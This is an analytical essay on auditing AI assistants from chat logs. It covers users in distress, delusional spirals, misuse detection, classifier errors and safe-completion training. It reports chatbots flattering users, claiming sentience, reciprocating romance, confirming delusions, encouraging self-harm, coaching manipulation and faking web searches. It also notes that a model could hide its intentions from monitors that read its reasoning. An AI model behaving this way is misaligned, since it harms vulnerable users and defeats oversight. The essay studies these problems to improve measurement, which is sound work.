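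Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of them in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that the results were usually within a factor of three of the rates in real ChatGPT use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, which is unsurprising because the chats date from 2023 and 2024.

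Replay works well for behavior that is wrong whatever the user wanted, such as pretending to have searched the web. It would work less well for the ambiguous spreadsheet request. If the new model also wrote a macro that deletes rows, the user wouldn't complain, because they never saw the new answer.

The old complaint could still help if the grader were given it. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in response to complaints. A scoring model given only the original LMSYS request scored the rewrite above the original reply 61% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 89%. The complaint showed what the user had wanted, and OpenAI has users' later messages for many of the requests it replays.

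### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A forecast can be accurate even if the graders are not. If a grader misses half of all invented facts in both the replayed and the real conversations, the two measured rates will match, but each will be half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Some graders also rely on the model's reasoning, and would work less well on a model that learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

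Sheahan and Carroll faced a related problem when they used GPT-5.4 to judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the preference. A comparison with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, provides better evidence. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models they both covered. Petri also uses AI judges, so this agreement makes favouritism towards one company less likely but doesn't rule out mistakes that all such judges make.

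Potts and Sudhof's replay shows how hard such mistakes are to detect. They gave 2,000 single WildChat requests to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, almost inevitably, since no user saw the new replies. Models have clearly improved since 2023, but the annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, may also have missed some errors that it would have made too. Potts and Sudhof trusted it on the original conversations partly because it was far more capable than the models that had written the replies. It had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself. An auditor could check for missed errors by looking up the facts in a random sample of the replies that the annotator passed, and by running any code on spare data.

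## Observation: estimating harm to users from their conversations

Harm usually happens after the conversation, so an auditor who has found a bad reply still has to find out what the user did next.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example. Someone who has gone two nights without sleep tells ChatGPT that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. Suppose the user is a man who then crashes his car. Before an auditor could say that ChatGPT caused the crash, everything in this table would have to be true:

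| Link in the chain | Does the log show it? |
|---|---|
| He writes that he can drive without sleep | Yes |
| He means it, and isn't joking or writing a story | Sometimes, from the rest of the conversation |
| ChatGPT encourages him | Yes |
| He drives | Only if he mentions it later |
| He crashes | Only if he mentions it later |
| He would not have driven without the encouragement | No |

Suppose 10,000 people send messages like his, half of them mean it, and ChatGPT encourages a fifth of those. That leaves 1,000 people. If one in ten of them drives and one in a hundred of those drivers crashes, there will be one crash. If half of them drive, there will be five crashes, but the logs would look much the same.

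### OpenAI's weekly figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (a state of extreme energy and elation), suicidal planning or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Signs | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
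| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions, so dividing one by the other does not give the number of such messages per person. OpenAI's example of emotional reliance is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the shares would count them more than once.

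OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so this figure doesn't show whether they would agree that a user was unwell, or that the shares are accurate. It also includes agreement by chance. Correcting for that gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%.

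At the time, OpenAI's chief executive put weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. On that basis, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 people a week, and the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would be 1.2 million.

These numbers are very sensitive to false positives, and OpenAI says that its system has to tolerate some of them to catch a useful share of the real cases. The announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. If 0.07% is simply the share of users that the system flags, and the system catches 80% of real cases, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives:

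| Specificity | People with real signs each week |
|---|---|
| 100% | 700,000 |
| 99.99% | 600,000 |
| 99.95% | 200,000 |
| 99.93% | 0 |

If specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.99%, the estimate falls by 400,000 people. Frequent users are more likely to be wrongly flagged, because every message is another chance for a mistake. If each user sends 25 messages in a week and the system wrongly flags one message in 50,000, it will wrongly flag about one user in 2,000, a specificity of 99.95%.

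A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. A weekly 0.07% could mean 560,000 people a year if the same people show signs every week, or 29 million if they are different people every week.

OpenAI has since reported more users, with over 900 million a week in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and over a billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The February update gives no new percentages. With a billion users, 0.07% would be 700,000 people, but there is little reason to expect that the percentage has stayed the same. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed.

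These counts can include people whom ChatGPT did not harm. The 1.2 million, for example, includes anyone who writes about suicide and then calls a helpline that ChatGPT recommended. To estimate harm more closely, an auditor would want to know how many of these people received a bad reply. OpenAI estimates that its update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it does not give the rate for ordinary traffic. If 10% of the 560,000 had been getting bad replies before the update, a 65% cut would leave 19,600 people a week still getting them, compared with 1,960 if the share had been 1%.

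Records that start from the injury give far smaller numbers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched incident reports for conversations in which an assistant encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in US users. The matches for 2025 included six cases of individual people, three safety tests and three general accounts, one based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. Most matches concerned physical harm or the lawsuits that followed it, so a conversation usually enters such a record only if someone publicly connects an injury to it. The true number of people harmed is probably far more than six and far fewer than the millions who show signs in a year, a range too wide to be much use.

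### Before OpenAI looked for distress

OpenAI did not routinely search conversations for psychological distress before 2025, so a low count from those years would mostly reflect the lack of searching. It did have safeguards and tests for self-harm, and since early 2023 it had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions. But in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that these early measures had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. It did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models until that October.

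*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that OpenAI's leaders received the first warnings about delusions in March 2025, when people began emailing them about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT had explained the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI had first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, with a team at MIT.

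A provider that starts searching for a problem will find more of it, even if the problem has not grown. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) offers some evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's searches. It collected 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Eighty-six said when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. This is consistent with a real rise that year. But the press also began covering "AI psychosis" widely in 2025, and people whose trouble had started earlier may never have connected it with a chatbot.

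### Claude conversations that could lead people astray

Anthropic's researchers tried to get further along the chain by examining what Claude told people as well as the state they were in. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using Clio. They consider people disempowered if they believe false things, or if their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. They had Claude rate each relevant conversation for its potential to do this, as none, mild, moderate or severe:

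| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly leaves significant decisions to Claude | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life |

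The researchers also rated whether users treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it, or were in a vulnerable state. They did not count any of these as disempowerment, but expected them to make it more likely.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for somebody asking about a marriage.

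Clio's published accuracy figures cover only topics, so Sharma and colleagues tested Claude's ratings separately. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would pass except when the human chose "severe". A moderate conversation that Claude rates as severe also passes. If this happened in one conversation in 2,000, it would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The study will also have missed some conversations, because a screening model first removed those that seemed irrelevant and lost just over 10% of the ones with moderate or severe ratings.

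Even a perfect reader of a conversation could not always tell whether Claude had distorted the user's beliefs, because that can depend on facts outside the text. In one group of severe cases, Claude assured users that they were being watched or persecuted, with phrases such as "this is stalking". Suppose the man who wanted to read his former girlfriend's messages is also following her, and she asks Claude why he always knows where she has been. The same answer would then be correct, even though her conversation could look very much like that of somebody with a delusion.

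### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues call their measure "potential" because conversations rarely show people's real values or what they do afterwards. A user who asks Claude to write a break-up message may send it and feel relieved, send it and regret it, or delete it, and the conversation could get the same rating in each case. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they would not connect a message drafted on Monday with the same person's regret in a new conversation on Friday.

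In conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, the researchers looked for signs that something had gone wrong, which they call "actualised" disempowerment. Of the 1.5 million conversations sampled, 0.048% (about 720) showed signs that people had adopted or acted on false beliefs, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs of actions that people regretted. One cluster describes some 50 people who sent messages that Claude had written or coached, many to partners or relatives, and later returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

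These cases are the closest the study comes to observing harm. Sharma and colleagues think the rates are probably a lower bound, because many people will never return to tell Claude what happened. But false positives could have pushed the estimates above the true rates, and the study's confidence intervals do not account for them.

The signs were also more common among people who were vulnerable or attached to Claude. Such people may be at greater risk, but someone who confides in Claude every day is also more likely to tell it how a break-up went, so their regrets are more likely to appear in the log.

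The study measures only effects on the user. In one cluster, Claude supplied romantic messages for users to send word for word, along with tactics for manipulating the recipient. The rating reflects how much the sender relied on Claude and omits any effect on the recipient, who may have been harmed more.

The finding that users tend to approve of such conversations comes from a different dataset, of more than 500,000 conversations that people rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average for all three kinds of potential, and also where there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But they were much less common than average where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had made value judgements or acted against their own values. An auditor who relied on ratings would therefore find some of the harm that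 users had noticed but miss users who still held false beliefs. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical Claude.

### Logs from people who came to harm

Researchers can also start with people who say a chatbot harmed them, then study their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses the logs of 19 such people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some volunteered through a survey advertised online and by word of mouth between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories, and the reporting confirmed the events in those participants' logs. The study therefore has some evidence about outcomes, which OpenAI's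 figures lack, but no diagnoses or medical records.

Five of the researchers read samples from the logs and listed 53 behaviours to look for, which the team cut to 28. A language model then labelled every message. The labels covered flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, delusions, claims that the chatbot was conscious, and thoughts of suicide or violence.

The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for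 longer anyway may have been more likely to send them.

The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbots responded with encouragement to the 82 messages about violence, a third in one place and 17% in another, a difference of about 13 messages. Some labels were also poor. The label for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, which was among those linked to longer conversations, hardly agreed with the researchers' own judgement (kappa = 0.08).

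These percentages don't show how common delusional spirals are among chatbot users. The team recruited people because they had come to harm, then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every log in the study was certain to contain some. We also don't know how many users these 19 were drawn from, so we can't calculate a rate.

The sample also does not show which patterns are dangerous, because everyone in it was harmed. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. If the researchers collected logs from 19 equally heavy users who were doing well and found such claims in 17 of them, the claims would be almost useless as a warning sign, but if they found them in only three, the claims would be worth searching for. The researchers accept that their labels also fit conversations without delusions, and advise against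 using them to decide which users are deluded. A provider can still use the labels to decide what to search for, as long as people then read the results.

### The missing comparison

A log also cannot show how a person would have fared without the assistant. Many people turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, so poor health among users is not in itself evidence that chatbots harmed them. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice.

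Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are in distress, and that 40% of them ask a chatbot for such advice, compared with 15% of the other 800. The chatbot will have 200 users, of whom 80 (40%) are in distress, compared with 120 (15%) of the 800 non-users. Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be in distress, although in this example the chatbot has had no effect on anybody. The same pattern would appear if it had made a few users worse, or if it had helped many of them a little.

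Knowing whether a person was ill before also doesn't establish whether a chatbot harmed them. Of the 185 reports of harm, 32.4% mentioned previous mental illness and 44.9% described a suspected new one. Some people who seemed well would have fallen ill that year anyway, and a chatbot could have made an existing illness worse.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who were in a similar state to begin with. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, nearly all of whom had received a mental health diagnosis at some point. It asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. It then related the answers to how people were doing, adjusting for their distress, suicidal thoughts, self-harm, hospital stays and use of AI. This is much better than a raw comparison, but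 the survey measured distress over the past 30 days, so if a chatbot had caused some of that distress, adjusting for it would hide part of the harm. Measuring distress before people start using a chatbot would avoid this.

### Designs that would help

The release of a new model can work as a natural experiment, because millions of people get the model on a date they did not choose. The models also differ enough to be worth comparing. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from May 2024 to July 2026, and found that newer ones respond much better when the crisis is obvious. If bad replies harm people, some outcome should improve after a better model is released.

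Comparing conversations from before and after a model's release is usually too weak a test of whether the model caused a change in harm. In the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models. It continued for months, whereas a new model should produce a sudden jump. The rise appeared even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't explain all of it. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

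A better method is to give the new model to a random half of users first and compare the two halves over the same weeks. The groups would have to be large. Suppose one user in 10,000 goes to hospital for self-harm in a given month, and a better model prevents a tenth of those cases. A provider would need about 15 million users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it studied only people who had recently shown signs of suicidal planning, and one in 100 of them went to hospital, it would need about 150,000 in each half. OpenAI's estimates suggest that ChatGPT has more such users than that in a single week. The provider would have to choose these people before they got the new model, because the model could change what people write and therefore whom the system flags.

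Harm should be measured with data from outside the log. If the provider counted suicidal messages, a colder model could appear to reduce harm by driving unhappy people to another company's chatbot. Hospital records would avoid this problem, but providers do not normally have them, and linking them to conversations would require users' consent and strict limits on who could see the linked data. Users who consented would probably differ from those who refused, but among those who consented, researchers could compare the hospital records of people randomly assigned to different models and use the log to see which replies each person received.

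Researchers can also start from medical records alone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. Such notes include a clinician's account of the illness, which chat logs lack, but they mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or the psychiatrist asked. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

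## Observation: inferring misuse from requests, accounts and patterns

Researchers can take years to work out whether an assistant has harmed people, but a provider has to decide how to respond to possible misuse while the account is still active. It can refuse a request, ban the account or, in rare cases, call the police. To choose well, it needs some idea of why the person is asking.

A single request is usually weak evidence of misuse. A provider can also look at the rest of the conversation, the account's earlier conversations, and other accounts that behave the same way. Each step strengthens the evidence but also means examining more conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

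### From one request to an account's history

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to read the messages on another person's phone. Twenty are stalkers, 20 are writing stories about stalkers, and 960 have other reasons. The provider then looks for two more clues:

| Evidence | Stalkers | Writers | Others | Share who are stalkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone question | 20 | 20 | 960 | 2% |
| Also, a later question in the same conversation about a woman's door locks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
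| Also, an earlier conversation about a former girlfriend who has moved away | 8 | 8 | 1 | 47% |

The two clues raise the share of stalkers from 2% to 47%. But if the provider bans the 17 remaining accounts, it will ban nine innocent people and miss 12 of the 20 stalkers. More clues of the same kind won't help much, because a story about a stalker can contain anything a stalker might write. They could rule out the one person left in the "others" column, which would raise the share to 50%. To do better, the provider would need evidence that fits only one explanation, such as chapters the user has been drafting for months.

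To find these 17 accounts, the provider has to search the earlier conversations of 30 people, 20 of whom are not stalkers. If it searched the history of everyone who asked about a phone, that would include 980 people who are not stalkers. Some families also share an account, so one person's question about locks may appear in the same history as another's complaints about an ex.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence for violent threats. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers should make fewer crude mistakes, such as taking a joke for a threat. But they are still reading a log, and could not tell the eight stalkers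 from the eight writers unless something in the log distinguished them.

### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

A user might write on Monday that he wants to hurt his former girlfriend, then open a new conversation on Friday and ask where people in her town usually park. If the assistant sees only the second conversation, the question looks harmless.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety summaries, OpenAI's attempt to solve this problem. A model trained for the task writes short, factual notes about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. ChatGPT can then withhold details, try to calm the user or suggest somewhere to get help. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI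 may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

The company tested these summaries, along with related changes to how ChatGPT follows a long conversation, on conversations designed to resemble high-risk ones. It reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
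| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and those would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply.

The test designers decided what the imaginary users intended, so they knew which reply was right. This is a good way to test whether ChatGPT can connect related clues, but it can't show how often ChatGPT connects real users' innocent remarks and treats them as a threat.

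OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, who will never write anything that leads to a summary. But the people at risk of unfair treatment are those who have a summary and an innocent purpose, like the story writers. OpenAI could test for this by giving ChatGPT a worrying summary followed by an ordinary request, and counting how often it refuses.

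Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention because a mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it. An average of about 4.3 could mean that nearly all the summaries had small flaws, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest score.

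### Many accounts acting alike

Anthropic's enforcement staff can run Clio without its minimum cluster sizes and trace the results back to accounts. They found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use such keywords to appear higher in search results, so a single request looks like ordinary marketing, and Tamkin and colleagues report that none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

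In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids this content but generally doesn't ban people for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Staff also traced a large amount of traffic to several accounts reselling access to Claude.

In these cases, the staff did not need to know the operators' ultimate aim, because running a network of automated accounts to abuse the service breaks the rules whatever the purpose. Similarly, an invented source is a failure whatever the user wanted. One person may request keywords for many reasons, but there are few innocent explanations for hundreds of automated accounts requesting the same ones.

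Similar conversations don't prove coordination, though. A teacher may set the same exercise for 200 students, and strangers copy prompts from the same forum. The most repeated jailbreak prompt mentioned earlier came from 211 WildChat users, who may never have met. Investigators therefore need evidence about how the accounts operate as well as what their users ask. A mistake also does more harm here, since a provider that bans everyone in the students' cluster falsely accuses 200 people at once. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster, and that a few authorised staff can read the flagged conversations first.

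Finding a network of accounts requires processing many innocent conversations, because nobody knows beforehand which accounts belong to it. But Anthropic excludes some customers from Clio's analysis, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so Clio could not find a network that operated entirely within those customers' accounts.

Companies' reports on misuse also draw their cases from investigations like these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The cases are good evidence that people attempt these things with Claude, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Anthropic chose them from the operations it had detected.

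### Comparing safety classifiers with another model

Most enforcement starts with safety classifiers, which scan conversations for signs of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

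Clusters with many flags but low scores pointed to false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés or job applications, possibly because these contain many personal details, as do attempts to track a person. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, such as how much damage a paladin does with a flaming sword.

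Other clusters had high scores, but the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in one about violent and sexual fiction and 31% in one about role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a missed conversation doesn't necessarily mean Claude gave a harmful reply, since Claude may have refused.

This comparison is useful for finding mistakes that are obvious once somebody looks, such as treating a paladin's sword as a threat. But the researchers treated the concern scores as the truth when judging the classifiers. If a convincing lie fooled both Claude and the classifiers, the comparison would count their shared mistake as a success. It could also count a correct flag as a false alarm. Someone who invents a career to defraud an employer will ask for much the same help as an honest applicant, and Claude will probably give both a low score.

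The correlation also compares averages for whole clusters, which can match even when the two methods disagree about every suspicious conversation. Suppose the classifiers flag 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster, and Claude gives high scores to a different 30. If the two methods picked out equal numbers of different conversations in every cluster, and that number varied between clusters, the correlation could be close to 1. To learn how accurate the classifiers are, Anthropic would have to use evidence from outside the conversations to investigate a random sample of accounts, including some that neither method found suspicious.

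### Five conversations in 250,000

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported how Americans were using Claude before the congressional elections. Its analysts used Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio, to study 250,000 conversations, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes as a random sample of US consumer conversations from 21 to 27 September. The counts in this table come from multiplying Anthropic's rounded percentages by 250,000:

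| Type of conversation | Share of all conversations | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaks Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

All four percentages are shares of every US conversation in the sample, whatever the topic. Five violations would be about 0.4% of the 1,275 conversations about elections, nearly 200 times the published figure. This is a better measure of how often people misuse Claude when they bring up an election.

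If the sample contained only five violations, the estimated rate would be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.0006% to 0.005%, or from about 650 to 4,700 violations per 100 million conversations.

The sample may have contained even fewer. According to EconoTimes, the 0.01% for voting advice is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the same is true of the 0.002%, Anthropic probably found one violation or none.

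The interval also leaves out classification errors. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 50,000 will find five violations in a sample that contains none. It may also have missed some. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) says the rules at that time prohibited promoting candidates, soliciting votes and spreading misinformation. A speech praising a candidate could be campaign material or homework for a rhetoric class. A campaign worker who wants help with a spreadsheet may never mention the campaign.

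A low rate also doesn't rule out a serious operation. The five conversations could have come from one account or from five different networks. A sample of US conversations would also miss most of those from a group abroad that writes propaganda for American voters.

In 2024, Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings, and the violations it saw were mainly political campaigning. That number depends on how hard the company looked as well as how much misuse there was, so we would learn little by comparing it with the 2026 percentage.

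Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of US conversations about elections or voting had risen from 0.51% to more than 5% by Election Day, and that misuse "remained rare". If one in 255 election conversations still broke the rules, those violations would have made up about 0.02% of all US conversations that day. That percentage would be ten times higher than before, even though people who discussed the election were behaving no worse.

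### When the accusation is wrong

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This total includes accounts that broke its commercial terms or its policy on which countries can use Claude, so it doesn't measure how many people had harmful plans. If 1% of the bans were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 14,500 accounts. Spending ten minutes on each case would have taken about 240,000 hours, or some 270 people working full-time for six months, so automated systems probably handled most of the cases.

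Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken. Many honest people will switch to another company's assistant rather than appeal, and some dishonest ones will appeal and win. The provider could instead draw a random sample of bans, mix them with accounts it did not ban, and have experienced investigators judge them all without knowing the original decisions. This would reveal careless bans, though the investigators would still struggle to judge accounts like those of the stalkers and the story writers.

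How much evidence a provider needs should depend on what it plans to do. If it wants to minimise the total cost of its mistakes, it should act when:

probability of misuse > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case)

If the provider considers a wrongful ban a quarter as bad as leaving a stalker's account active, it should ban anyone who is more than 20% likely to be a stalker. In the example with 1,000 people, asking about door locks would be enough for a ban, since a third of those who asked were stalkers. If the provider considers a wrongful report to the police as bad as a missed stalker, it should report only people who are more than 50% likely to be stalkers, and none of the evidence in the example makes anyone that likely to be one. These weightings are moral judgements, and the probabilities depend on a guess about how many askers are stalkers,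 but writing both down at least lets other people challenge them.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It sensibly keeps its criteria flexible, because somebody planning an attack may leave out the target, the means or the time. But flexible criteria will also lead to reports about more people who were never going to hurt anyone. An auditor should ask how many reports OpenAI makes and what the police find when they follow them up.

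### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A provider can avoid some of these guesses by judging the reply. In August 2025, OpenAI described such a training method, called safe-completions, which it had used for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of the earlier approach, in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

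With the new method, the model earns a reward for each reply in training:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal may score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.6. For requests about wrongdoing, the main standard is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier.

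An auditor can apply this standard without knowing who asked. If the policy forbids working instructions for secretly installing spyware, a reply that contains them fails, whether it went to the father, the stalker, the novelist or the security trainer. The auditor can count such replies, rate how dangerous they are, and check whether the other replies contained anything useful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 was a more capable model in general, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Three to five human reviewers then compared the replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

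| Models compared | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, trained on safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the matched pair, which is the fairer test, the new method made replies much more helpful and about as safe as before. An AI judge rated the matched model slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

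GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results still depend on intent in three ways. A classifier labelled the prompts benign, ambiguous or malicious from their wording alone, and Yuan and colleagues accept that such labels are subjective and that the classifier leaned towards "malicious". The harm ratings include the likelihood that someone will get hurt, which depends partly on who is asking. And if a user states a clear intention to do harm, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to others.

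The security trainer who needs working details will still get only an overview, and an audit based on the policy will count that as correct. OpenAI has decided that honest users like the trainer should go without some information so that people like the stalker don't get it. That is often a reasonable choice, but how many people it affects and how much they lose depend on why they asked.

Some requests are difficult because even a general answer can enable harm. A stalker may need to learn only that phone-monitoring apps exist, which is also what a worried father needs to know. For other requests, the danger depends entirely on how people use the reply. A résumé, a love letter or a campaign speech can be harmless in itself and still help someone deceive an employer, a partner or a voter. An auditor who judged only Claude's replies would have found nothing wrong with the spam network's lists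 of search-engine keywords. Anthropic discovered the network by comparing accounts.

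## Studies that question users as well as reading their logs

A provider can ask users why they sent a request, and only studies that do this gather direct evidence of intent. The answers can be wrong, as some people's labels for their own search queries seemed to be. But users don't infer their answers from the text of the request, as annotators do with their labels, so researchers can compare the two.

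An assistant can ask "What did you need this for?" straight after a reply, so that the answer is about one request and the user still remembers the reason. A later survey linked to the user's account can cover more, but people tend to answer it in general terms. An interviewer can follow up on a vague answer. People can donate their chat histories to researchers and answer questions about themselves. Researchers can also run a randomised trial, in which they assign participants a task or a version of the assistant and keep the logs.

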